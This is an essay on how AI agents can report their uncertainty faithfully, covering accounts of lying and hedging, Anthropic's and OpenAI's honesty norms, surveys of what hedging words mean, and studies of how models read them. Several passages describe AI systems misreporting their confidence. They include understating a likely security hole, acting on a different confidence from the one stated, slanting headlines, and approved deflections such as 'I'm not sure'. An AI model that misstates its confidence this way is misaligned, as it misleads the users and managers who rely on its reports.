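Subtracting credence from stated confidence also handles understatement poorly. In an example of Marsili's, a political leader has a credence of 0.75 that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. Saying "certainly" overstates this by 0.25, and saying "perhaps", if it conveys 0.5, understates it by the same amount. Most people would find the overstatement less honest. Jung's formula gives +0.25 and −0.25, and it is unclear what a negative degree of lying would be. Dropping the minus sign would give both statements the same degree of lying.

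Marsili's explanation is that a hedge both expresses a lower degree of belief and reduces the speaker's commitment to the claim. Someone who says "perhaps" gives a weaker guarantee that the claim is true, and with enough hedging, the speaker is no longer asserting it. Suppose Pablo is certain that it isn't raining in Madrid and tells Carmen, "Maybe it is raining in Madrid." If Carmen complains later, Pablo can answer that he only raised a possibility. Marsili concludes that Pablo misled Carmen without lying to her, however sure he was.

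A true statement can mislead. When persecutors looking for Saint Athanasius met him on the Nile without recognising him, they asked whether Athanasius was nearby. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. A rule against lying would allow both this reply and Pablo's, so it is too weak a standard for an agent that often hedges.

### Three test cases

To compare the accounts, suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of three claims and adopts whatever confidence the agent's wording conveys. Suppose also that a flat assertion conveys 0.9, "likely" conveys 0.7 and "possible" conveys 0.4. These figures are illustrative, since people differ about what such words mean.

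| Agent's credence and wording | Standard definition of a lie | Marsili's condition | Expected damage to the reader's credence in the claim | Strength of assertion minus belief (Jung) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, flat assertion | Not met | Not met | 0.08 | +0.3 |
| 0.3, "likely" | Depends on the reading | Met | 0.12 | +0.4 |
| 0.9, "possible" | Not met | Not met | 0.09 | −0.5 |

People make flat assertions like the one at 0.6 every day. Trpin and colleagues see nothing particularly wrong with a weather forecaster who announces that it will be sunny when a good model gives a 70% chance of sun. On the figures assumed here, a flat assertion stops doing expected harm at exactly 0.7, because 0.9 and 0.5 are equally far from 0.7. At 0.6, it leaves the reader worse off in expectation than if the agent had said nothing. Even at 0.7, the flat assertion would not help the reader, whereas saying "70%"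 would.

All the revised accounts treat an agent as dishonest if it calls a claim "likely" when its credence is 0.3. The standard definition agrees if the agent is asserting that the event is likely. The agent then believes its assertion is false, so it is telling an ordinary lie. Trpin and colleagues say the same of a forecaster who privately expects a 70% chance of sun and announces a 50% chance. If "likely" only shows how strongly the agent commits to the claim, the standard definition fails again, as it does in Kermit's case. Marsili generally prefers this second reading of such words, because otherwise "certainly" would mean "I am certain that", and anyone who said it with a credence of 0.9 would be insincere.

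Calling a claim "possible" at a credence of 0.9 is the hardest case to condemn as a lie, because the statement is true. Krauss's requirement applies to the proposition that the speaker asserts. If that proposition is "this is possible", a reader who accepts it is better off, and the harm concerns a different proposition that the agent never asserted. The report is still unfaithful, because it leaves the reader with a credence of 0.4 when the agent's is 0.9. If a coding agent is 90% sure that its program has a security hole but reports "a possible issue", a manager may ship the program without checking it.

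### Anthropic's and OpenAI's norms

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to do more than avoid lying. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has" and counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty. Anthropic released the document on 21 January and uses it directly in training, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

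The phrase "more or less" means that the norm forbids both overstating and understating confidence. An agent violates it by flatly asserting a claim when its credence is 0.6, or by calling a claim "possible" when its credence is 0.9, though neither is a lie on Marsili's account. An agent that chose "possible" to avoid an argument would also break the rule against vagueness. A model can't satisfy the norm by qualifying everything, and Askell and Carlsmith separately warn against help that is "watered-down" and "hedge-everything". The norm depends on Claude having a degree of confidence to convey, which remains unproven.

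OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives more detailed instructions in a section called "Express uncertainty". OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 section is still useful as a worked-out view of when a model should hedge, though some of its rules may no longer be in force.

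Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Greater uncertainty and higher stakes both strengthen the case for hedging. This rule is compatible with faithfulness if it determines which doubts to mention, but not if high stakes would lead a model to describe a small risk as a large one. For example, an agent that thinks a mushroom is 95% likely to be safe can say so and still advise against eating it.

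OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking does not by itself determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes were worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. An agent with credence p would expect 4p points from a confident answer, 1 + 2p from a hedged one and 2 from giving none. Hedging would never beat both alternatives, so the agent should answer confidently above 0.5 and give no answer below it. If a confident wrong answer scored −4 instead, hedging would be best for credences between 0.5 and about 0.83. OpenAI's demand for more caution when errors do more harm makes sense on this arithmetic, but the ranking does not specify the size of the penalty.

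The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec matches a model's wording to its confidence. A model with no leading guess should say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", while "I think" or "It might be" is better for a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. The Model Spec also treats needless hedging as a fault. In one example, a user asks for an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard formula computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model that has memorised it should give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor flaw. If asked for the hash of "gremlin", which it has not memorised, the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool, because giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model adds "I believe".

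Some of the approved answers misreport what the model knows. In one example, a developer doesn't want users to learn that its chatbot runs on GPT-4, and tells the bot to deny knowledge or deflect. The approved reply begins "I'm not sure". In another, a user tries to get the model to confirm that certain chemicals make a weapon, and the approved reply is that the model is not aware of any such use. OpenAI acknowledges that this reply is a lie of omission but ranks it above revealing the information. These exceptions may be defensible, but they mean that a user could not always take "I'm not sure" as a report of the model's uncertainty. Anthropic has a different rule for the first kind of case. Askell and Carlsmith let Claude adopt a company's product persona but forbid it from directly denying that it is Claude.

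In the 2025 Model Spec, expressing uncertainty was also easier to override than truthfulness. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness, while context alone can override a guideline, and "Express uncertainty" was a guideline. A model might therefore hedge less for a user who seemed to want short, punchy answers, even if the user hadn't asked it to. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and lists "calibrated expression of uncertainty" among the behaviours that may need their own training techniques.

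### Informed judgement

An agent can hold different credences at different stages of a task, so a norm of faithfulness must specify which one to report. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. On first impression, the agent has a credence of 0.8 that they are. It then reads the relevant trials, finds that most were small, and lowers its credence to 0.6. However, a health agency states on its website, without qualification, that the combination is safe. The agent's informed judgement is its credence after weighing all of this, which here is 0.6.

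Reporting the first impression would accurately convey a credence that the agent once had. But a user who asks an agent to research a question reasonably assumes that the answer reflects the research. OpenAI's 2025 guidance likewise tells models to use reasoning and tools to become more certain where they can, and to express the uncertainty that remains. An agent can still be honest when it answers before doing the research, if it makes that clear.

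If the agent repeated the agency's position as its own, it would misreport its credence, even if the position turned out to be right. The position is still evidence, often very good evidence, and an agent that weighs it properly will usually end up close to it. Where the two differ, the agent can report both by saying that the agency considers the combination safe and that its own confidence in this is about 60%. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

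An official figure can also be out of date. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. A model fails if it gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as the current population, because that knowledge is probably stale. The approved answer follows a web search and gives a recent estimate of about 6.97 million. On some subjects, though, OpenAI has prescribed the model's position. Its 2025 guidance has models treat their own consciousness as an open question, whatever credence they may hold.

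An informed judgement also requires the agent to have made a judgement. If a model outputs "70%" because a number seemed to be expected, without assessing the claim, the figure doesn't report a credence. Someone who found only that the model's credence wasn't 0.7 would miss this fault. The model is more like Marsili's politician than like a liar.

### Choosing words for their effect

The formula for expected damage supports matching words to credence. If a reader adopts whatever confidence x the agent conveys, the expected error is smallest when x equals the agent's own credence c. An agent that wants such a reader to be accurate will therefore make the same statement as one that wants to be sincere.

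An objection arises because readers already have opinions. If the aim is to leave them with accurate credences, perhaps an agent should say whatever will produce them. Krauss discusses such a case, raised by an anonymous referee. A has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and knows that B's is 0.9. A also knows that B's evidence will keep B's credence from falling much below 0.6 whatever A says. So A tells B that the claim is false, and B's credence drops to about 0.6. This is a lie on Marsili's condition, because A thinks the denial more likely false than true, but not on Krauss's requirement, because A expects B to be better off. Krauss accepts this result as a justifiable drawback of the account.

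The policy is hard to follow with more than one reader. Suppose readers average their own credence with the one the agent states. The agent must then say "30%" to bring a reader from 0.9 to 0.6, and "100%" to bring another from 0.2 to 0.6. If the two readers compare notes, neither can tell what the agent thinks, and both have reason to stop trusting its numbers. Readers who expected these adjustments would correct for them, and the agent would then have to correct for their corrections. No single adjustment would suit all the readers of a published answer with an audience of thousands.

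The policy also assumes that the agent's credence is the right one for the reader to have. B's credence may be 0.9 because B has evidence that A has never seen. If A says "60%" and gives its reasons, B can combine the two sets of evidence and perhaps reach a better credence than either held before. B can't do this if A has adjusted its report to correct for B's supposed error.

The objection is right only that an agent should choose hedges by what readers generally understand them to mean. If most readers take "possible" to mean about 20%, an agent with a credence of 0.5 should use another word to state its credence accurately. It is then adjusting to a shared language rather than to one reader's existing opinion.

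Small misstatements may also do more harm over time than they seem to. Trpin and colleagues simulated a player who tries to work out which of eleven coins a magician is tossing, where the coins' probabilities of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The player, an idealised Bayesian reasoner, updates on the tosses and on the magician's misleading predictions, and adjusts how far to trust the magician. The simulations suggested that partial lies do more damage in the long run than outright ones. The player soon catches an outright liar, but partial lies often turn out true, so the player keeps trusting their source. The model is far simpler than any real conversation, and Trpin and colleagues offer the result as a hypothesis for testing. But the mechanism could apply to an agent that habitually rounds 0.4 up to "likely", since four in ten of those claims would still come true.

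### Known overconfidence

Another objection is that an agent should correct its stated number when it knows it is overconfident. If it is inclined to say "90%" but has been right on only 60% of similar questions, it should say "60%".

That would be unfaithful only until the agent lowered its credence to match, which a fully rational agent would do immediately. Krauss relies on the principle, widely accepted among epistemologists, that rational agents expect their own credences to be more accurate than any others they could adopt.

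A language model may be less unified than this, because training might teach it to state lower numbers without changing whatever guides its other behaviour. Such a model could say it is 60% sure that a backup exists and then delete the original file without checking, as if it were nearly certain. The 60% might be well calibrated and useful to a reader, but it would not be the confidence the model acts on. A more informative answer would say that the model's first estimate was 90%, that it has been right about 60% of the time on such questions, and that it therefore settles on 60%. That answer is honest only if the model then acts as if it were 60% sure. If a developer rescales the number after the model produces it, the result is the developer's estimate of the system's reliability, and the interface should label it as such.

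### Vague credences

An agent may not have an exact credence. Someone may be fairly confident that a colleague will accept a job offer, yet there may be no fact about whether their credence is 0.68 or 0.72. Philosophers sometimes represent such a state by a range, say from 0.6 to 0.8. If rewording a question makes a model's answers vary within such a range, the model may have a vague credence, or the variation may be measurement error.

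On this view, "70%" claims more precision than the agent has. The objection is somewhat reasonable for "71.5%", but much less so for round numbers, which readers usually take as approximate. An agent can also say "about 70%" or "somewhere between 60% and 80%". In 2025, OpenAI recommended approximate terms and ranges for uncertain quantities. For example, a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age can answer "over 100" or "100-150", but should not answer "127".

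Under the same guidance, models were to avoid stating probabilities as percentages unless a user or developer asked for them, and to use ordinary conversational language instead. This avoids false precision, but a reader who sees "probably" can't tell whether the agent's credence is vague or whether the agent has an exact credence and chose a vague word for it. Vague wording is faithful when it is about as vague as the credence behind it. An agent that has a credence of 0.9 and says "it could go either way" is hiding its confidence, which is the sort of vagueness that Askell and Carlsmith rule out.

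Vagueness also blurs the line between sincerity and lying. If an agent's credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, there may be no answer to whether it is more confident that the claim is true or false. Marsili's condition then doesn't settle whether a flat assertion is a lie, which fits Marsili's view that intuitions about such cases are also unclear. The norm of faithfulness is easier to apply, because a flat assertion conveys much more confidence than any credence in that range and so overstates the agent's credence whether or not it is a lie.

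### "50%" and "I don't know"

Marsili distinguishes a credence of 0.5, which is the opinion that a claim is exactly as likely to be true as false, from having no opinion and therefore no credence in the claim at all. People sometimes use "50%" to mean "I don't know", but the politician who has never considered whether a statement is true has no credence in it, and would misreport this by saying "50%".

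An agent with definite credences should still often say "I don't know" when "50%" would be wrong. If someone asks it who produced an obscure film and it considers twenty people equally likely, its credence in each is 0.05, and naming one of them at "50%" would overstate its confidence tenfold. "I don't know" correctly conveys that the agent has no leading guess, which is how OpenAI used the phrase in its 2025 guidance.

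The two answers also give a reader different information about whether to look further. An agent that has examined a coin and found it fair has a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads, and more study of the coin won't change it. An agent that has never heard of a company may also settle on 0.5 when asked whether it made a profit last year, but a look at the accounts could move that credence close to 0 or 1. Saying "50%" would report the agent's credence accurately in both cases, but the reader wouldn't learn that the answer about the company is easy to find. "I don't know, but its annual report would settle it" is more useful there. If the user also wants a number, the agent can add that it has no reason to lean either way.

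## Surveys of what hedging words mean to people and to models

An agent can choose hedging words by what readers take them to mean only if readers broadly agree on their meaning. Readers do agree on some words, but with others, even people who drafted a sentence together can disagree about what it means.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the CIA office responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording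 what odds they had in mind. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, reports that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 at one end to 80 to 20 at the other.

Kent worried more that the authors had misunderstood one another than that the reader had misunderstood them. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and its members might have spent months agreeing on words without agreeing on the judgements behind them.

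Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support or readers would notice. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
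| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

The chart leaves out "possible". Kent wanted writers to use the word only for important matters whose chances they could not estimate at all, so in his usage it is closer to "I don't know" than to any probability. He also wanted them never to modify it with words such as "serious" or "distinct".

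Kent also considered doubled hedges such as "we believe it is likely". If a reader takes each part to mean 75% and multiplies them, the result is about 56%. Kent thought that writers almost never intend this, and that "likely" alone should set the odds. Language models often produce similar combinations, such as "I think it's probably", and surveys of single words do not measure how people read these combinations.

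Some of Kent's colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted the whole project. They liked phrases such as "may well" because these suggest odds without committing the writer to any, which Kent regarded as fudging. But Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Kent eventually gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

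### What readers take the words to mean

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same journal issue, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 of the policy officers they wrote for. It counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" met this threshold, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%. "Possibly" fell short, with only 53% of analysts within 10 points of its most common answer, 50%. Answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks. The policy officers tended to give lower figures than the analysts. For "highly likely", their most common answer was 80%, compared with 90% for the analysts.

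*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared average answers from 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions differed and the respondents included students, doctors and science writers. As a rule of thumb, the paper found that adding "very" roughly halves an expression's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and that a negative prefix such as "un-" does the same but moves the expression to the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of certainty, "very likely" means about 85% and "unlikely" about 15%.

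Averages can agree across studies even when the people within each study disagree, so the spread of individual answers also matters. Two more recent online surveys show this spread. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider collected answers from 123 people in 2019 for the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. Kucharski describes a quiz with over 5,000 participants in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and Thimons (2026) calculated the range of its answers in *Tidy Tuesday*.

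| Expression | Wark's analysts, most common answer | University of Illinois, median (middle 50%) | Kucharski's quiz, median (middle 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90 | 95 (90–98) | 95 (90–99) |
| Highly likely | 90 | 90 (80–95) | 90 (75–95) |
| Probable | 75 | 70 (60–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Likely | 70 | 70 (65–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Could happen | 50 | – | 40 (15–60) |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 (10–30) | 20 (5–30) |
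| Improbable | – | 10 (5–22.5) | 10 (1–30) |
| Highly unlikely | – | 5 (5–10) | 5 (1–20) |

(Wark's wording differed slightly: "almost certainly", "probably" and "could".)

The typical meanings of common hedging words have hardly changed in sixty years, but individual readers still differ a good deal. At least one in ten of Kucharski's participants put "likely" at 60% or below, and at least one in ten put it at 85% or above. Neither online survey had a representative sample. The Illinois respondents were mostly undergraduates, and Kucharski's were mainly native English speakers, many of them highly educated. In the Illinois survey, 86% of answers ended in 0 or 5, so a difference of a few points between two words means little.

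### "Possible" and its relatives

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception because one group of respondents put it near zero and another near 50%. Kent had noticed both uses. In one, something is possible if it is neither certain nor ruled out. In the other, "possible" comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a low chance, perhaps below 20% or 30%.

The average of such answers matches almost no one's interpretation of the word. If half the readers take "possible" to mean 5% and half take it to mean 50%, the average is 27.5%. An agent that says "possible" when its credence is 27.5% will mislead both groups.

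People still disagree about what "possibility" means when it has an adjective. In Kucharski's quiz, "realistic possibility" had the widest spread of the 19 phrases. The median answer was 60%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%. Kent found almost the same range for "serious possibility" among the people who had chosen that phrase.

### Negative words and context

Some studies have found that people agree less about negative words such as "unlikely" than about positive ones. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public what four such phrases meant in US intelligence reports. Their best estimates varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" (about 13). One explanation is that a positive word draws attention to reasons the event might occur, while a negative word leaves people thinking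 about its absence. Another is that people notice events that happen more than events that don't, and so get less practice judging unlikely ones.

The gap is much smaller in Kucharski's data, where the standard deviations were 11.3 points for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely". Part of the larger gap elsewhere may come from misreadings. A few people who answer 80% for "unlikely", because they are thinking of the chance that the event won't happen, can widen the spread a lot. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski removes the most extreme answers before analysis to exclude mistakes of this kind, such as reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

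Positive and negative words also differ in what they suggest a reader should do. In an experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was described as "some possibility" as when it was described as "quite uncertain", although a separate group assigned the two phrases the same probability. Kent had noticed that a writer who calls a 30% chance of something serious "improbable" makes important news sound like a reason to stop worrying. A hedge can therefore match an agent's credence and still push the reader towards the wrong decision.

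Context affects how people interpret hedging words more in some settings than in others. Wark's respondents judged some expressions both alone and in sentences from intelligence documents, and their most common answers in the two cases were within 10 points of each other. Wintle and colleagues' participants put "unlikely" at 22% on average when they saw it alone and 29% when they saw it in a report. In sentences about climate change, however, David Budescu and colleagues obtained averages of 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", only 10 points apart. Those interpretations also varied with people's politics and beliefs about climate change.

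People also assign a higher probability to the same hedge when the outcome is severe. Bonnefon (2006) attributes this to politeness. A speaker who is sure the listener will pay may say "it is possible you will have to pay for my lunch" to soften the demand. Listeners who expect speakers to soften bad news will assume it is more likely than the hedge suggests. If an AI agent tells a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant and means exactly that, the patient may think the agent is being tactful and infer a higher probability than it meant.

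### Official scales

Several institutions have tried to remove this variation by assigning a probability range to each word. One is the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), divides the scale from 1% to 99% into seven adjoining ranges, each with two permitted terms. "Likely" and "probable" both cover 55–80%, and "unlikely" and "improbable" both cover 20–45%. In the surveys, though, readers gave "improbable" about half the probability they gave "unlikely".

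The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven ranges but leaves gaps between them. "Highly unlikely" runs from about 10% to 20% and "unlikely" from about 25% to 35%. The gaps discourage analysts from arguing over borderline cases, but they leave an estimate of 22% without a term. The scale defines "realistic possibility" as 40% to just under 50%, while the median reader in Kucharski's quiz put it at 60%, which is more likely than not.

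The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its hedging words with overlapping probability ranges. "Likely" means anything above 66% and "very likely" anything above 90%, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both. The IPCC does not intend "likely" to stop where "very likely" begins, though readers may reasonably assume that it does.

All three institutions separate likelihood from confidence, by which they mean how strong the basis for a judgement is. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning with high confidence because many good polls show a tie, or with low confidence because there are no polls. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence,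 to stop readers from mixing them up. When an AI agent writes "low confidence" beside a claim, the reader can't tell whether it means that the claim is improbable or that the evidence is weak.

### Whether readers follow the scales

A scale helps only readers who use it. In an early exercise, the answers of 23 NATO officers did not follow Kent's scale, even though the officers already knew it.

Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the US ranges. All participants read the same eight sentences from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a table of the official ranges, and a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase. The fourth saw the range in brackets within the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

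The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. For example, if a participant thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the score is 10/19, or 53%.

| Presentation | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
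|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the mouse-over did little because about half of the participants never used them. Only the brackets made a large difference, and even this may overstate how well they work, because participants could simply copy the range they were shown. Even so, almost a fifth of their best estimates fell outside it. In a similar experiment with IPCC sentences, Budescu and colleagues found that best estimates fell inside the official range only 30% of the time with brackets and 21% without. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's overlapping ranges are part of the reason.

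Another approach is to fit the scale to the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, set the boundaries between words from people's own answers and found that the resulting climate scale communicated better than the IPCC's. In the simplest version of this method, the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" is the number that people choose equally often for both. Such a scale suits words that most people place in the same region, but not "possible", which the two groups of readers place differently.

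### A credence of 0.15 in words

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.15 that a software update will delete some users' files. Each scale requires different wording.

| Scale | Prescribed wording for 15% | Typical reading without the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | None (15% falls between two grades) | – |
| ODNI | "Very unlikely" or "highly improbable" | "Very unlikely": about 10% |
| UK government | "Highly unlikely" | 5% |
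| IPCC | "Unlikely" | 20% |

The 5% and 20% figures are medians from Kucharski's quiz. The quiz did not include "very unlikely", so the table applies the halving rule to the 20% for "unlikely".

These differences are large enough to affect decisions. A manager who delays any update with more than a 10% risk of deleting files should delay this one, which has a 15% risk by the agent's own credence. But the manager will release it if an agent calls the deletion "highly unlikely" and the manager reads that as 5%. If another agent says "unlikely" and the manager reads that as 20%, the manager will delay it. Both agents would have followed an official scale correctly. Without a scale, "unlikely" is reasonable for a credence of 0.15, though on a contested subject some readers will read it as a far higher chance. "Unlikely (about 15%)" is safer than any of the words alone.

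### How models read the words

Language models learn from text written by people, so one would expect them to learn roughly what people mean by hedges. An early study by Sileo and Moens (2023) tested whether models could tell which of two expressions conveys the higher probability and reason about combinations of such expressions, but it did not compare the models' answers with people's.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) made that comparison in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, using the 123 Illinois respondents as the human group. The difference from people was statistically significant on 11 of 17 expressions for GPT-3.5 and on 12 for GPT-4. GPT-4's median differed from the human one by 15 points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

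Language could matter much more. When Tang and colleagues asked the questions in Chinese, GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65. The translation may be responsible, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", as in suspecting that something is true. An agent that translates a report can change how likely an event sounds without changing any numbers.

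People also differ from one another, so these results are less bad for the models than they sound. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker hedges a claim that an outsider cannot check, such as whether the speaker's boss has two pets. They then asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Individual people's answers differed from the human average by about 9 points, and GPT-4's by less than 5. A model can therefore differ detectably from the human distribution and still be closer to its centre than a typical person is. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so a model that has learned the usual meaning of "likely" may not allow for readers who take it differently.

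In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 newer models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times for the probability conveyed by each of eleven expressions and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's human figures. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave somewhat higher numbers than people to both positive and negative hedges. The gap seemed about 2 points larger for negative hedges, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm this difference.

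"Possible" produced the largest gap, with an average of about 51% for the models and 37% for people. This is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding than it looks, because the human average lies between two groups who use the word differently. The models' 51% is close to what one of those groups means, and to the most common answer among Wark's analysts, so the models mostly used one of the word's human meanings. An agent that does this when it writes will still mislead readers who use the other meaning.

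Asking models to explain their answers usually made each model more consistent but didn't bring them closer to people or to one another. It also caused odd failures. In several trials, the small model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of about 1%, because it had estimated how often anyone would type the exact text of the prompt.

### The antonym test

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" divide the scale evenly. For a pair of opposites w and v, they computed

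D = μ(w) + μ(v) − 100

where μ is the average percentage assigned to a word. If "likely" means 80% and "unlikely" 20%, D is zero. A negative D means that the two words together fall short of 100.

| Pair | D for the 19 models | D for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 |

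The human gaps were found as early as 1967, when Lichtenstein and Newman, in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, reported averages of 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely", a D of −10. Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule predicts such gaps. If "likely" is 70%, the rule puts "unlikely" at 15%, so D is −15. It puts "very likely" at 85% and "very unlikely" at 7.5%, so D is −7.5. Both values of D are very close to the human figures in the table.

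A person who reads "likely" as 70% and "unlikely" as 15% has made no error, though Petridis and colleagues compare the shortfall to a known error in which people's probabilities for complementary outcomes don't sum to 100%. The probability axioms that Li and colleagues tested apply to credences in a statement and its negation. They don't require the readings of two English words to sum to 100%, and "unlikely" may be the stronger word. The models' readings come closer to that sum than people's do, which is a small departure from ordinary usage and not a sign of better reasoning.

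Some of that departure may come from the age of the human figures. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's usage may have shifted since 1990. In Kucharski's data, average answers for "likely" and "unlikely" give a D of about −8, halfway between the older human result and the models', but "probable" and "improbable" still give about −15.

### From number to word and back

The third test checked whether each model converts consistently between numbers and phrases. Petridis and colleagues gave a model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that describes that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 15 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, its error is 5 points.

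A model that ignored the number and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, so anything worse than that is useless. Even a perfectly consistent model can't reach zero if it has only a few phrases. With k evenly spaced values to choose from, the average error is at least 25/k, which is 2.5 points for ten values.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, 4.5 points; the minimum possible with the 15 values it used was 1.7. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6 points and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 15. Four models had average errors above 25 points, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, though each family included only a few models.

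A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that turned 15 into "likely" and "likely" back into 15 would score perfectly but mislead readers. The test is therefore informative only alongside the comparison to human meanings. The strongest models did fairly well on both.

### When a model disagrees with the speaker

An AI agent often reports other people's uncertainty as well as its own, for example when it summarises a scientific paper. To do so accurately, it must separate the source's confidence from its own opinion. Belem and colleagues tested this by replacing the uncheckable claims with general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. If Maria believes it is "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, she expresses the same confidence as she would if she had named the wrong city.

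The models interpreted hedging words as expressing lower probabilities when the claim was false. Among the six best performers, the average difference between true and false claims was 7 points, much larger than the difference people showed. For "possible", the models' difference was 49.5 points. The models seem to have used their own knowledge to interpret this word, the vaguest one. On 400 further claims, nine of the ten models showed the same bias, with differences of about 6 to 17 points.

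The bias also appeared when ChatGPT wrote headlines. Belem and colleagues gave it two short passages with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the climate claim, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccination and autism.

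The first headline overstates how confident the imaginary scientists were, and the second understates it. Many readers would welcome the second headline's caution because vaccines don't cause autism, but a faithful summary would report the scientists' confidence accurately and add separately that other evidence contradicts them. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may differ in current models.

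### Why word knowledge is not faithful use

To report its uncertainty faithfully, an agent must have a credence in the claim, detect that credence, and choose words that convey it. The vocabulary tests cover only part of the last step. The experimenter supplies a word and asks for a number, or supplies a number and asks for a word, so the tests don't measure the model's own confidence in a claim. A model could therefore know exactly what "certain" means and still say it is certain when it is not.

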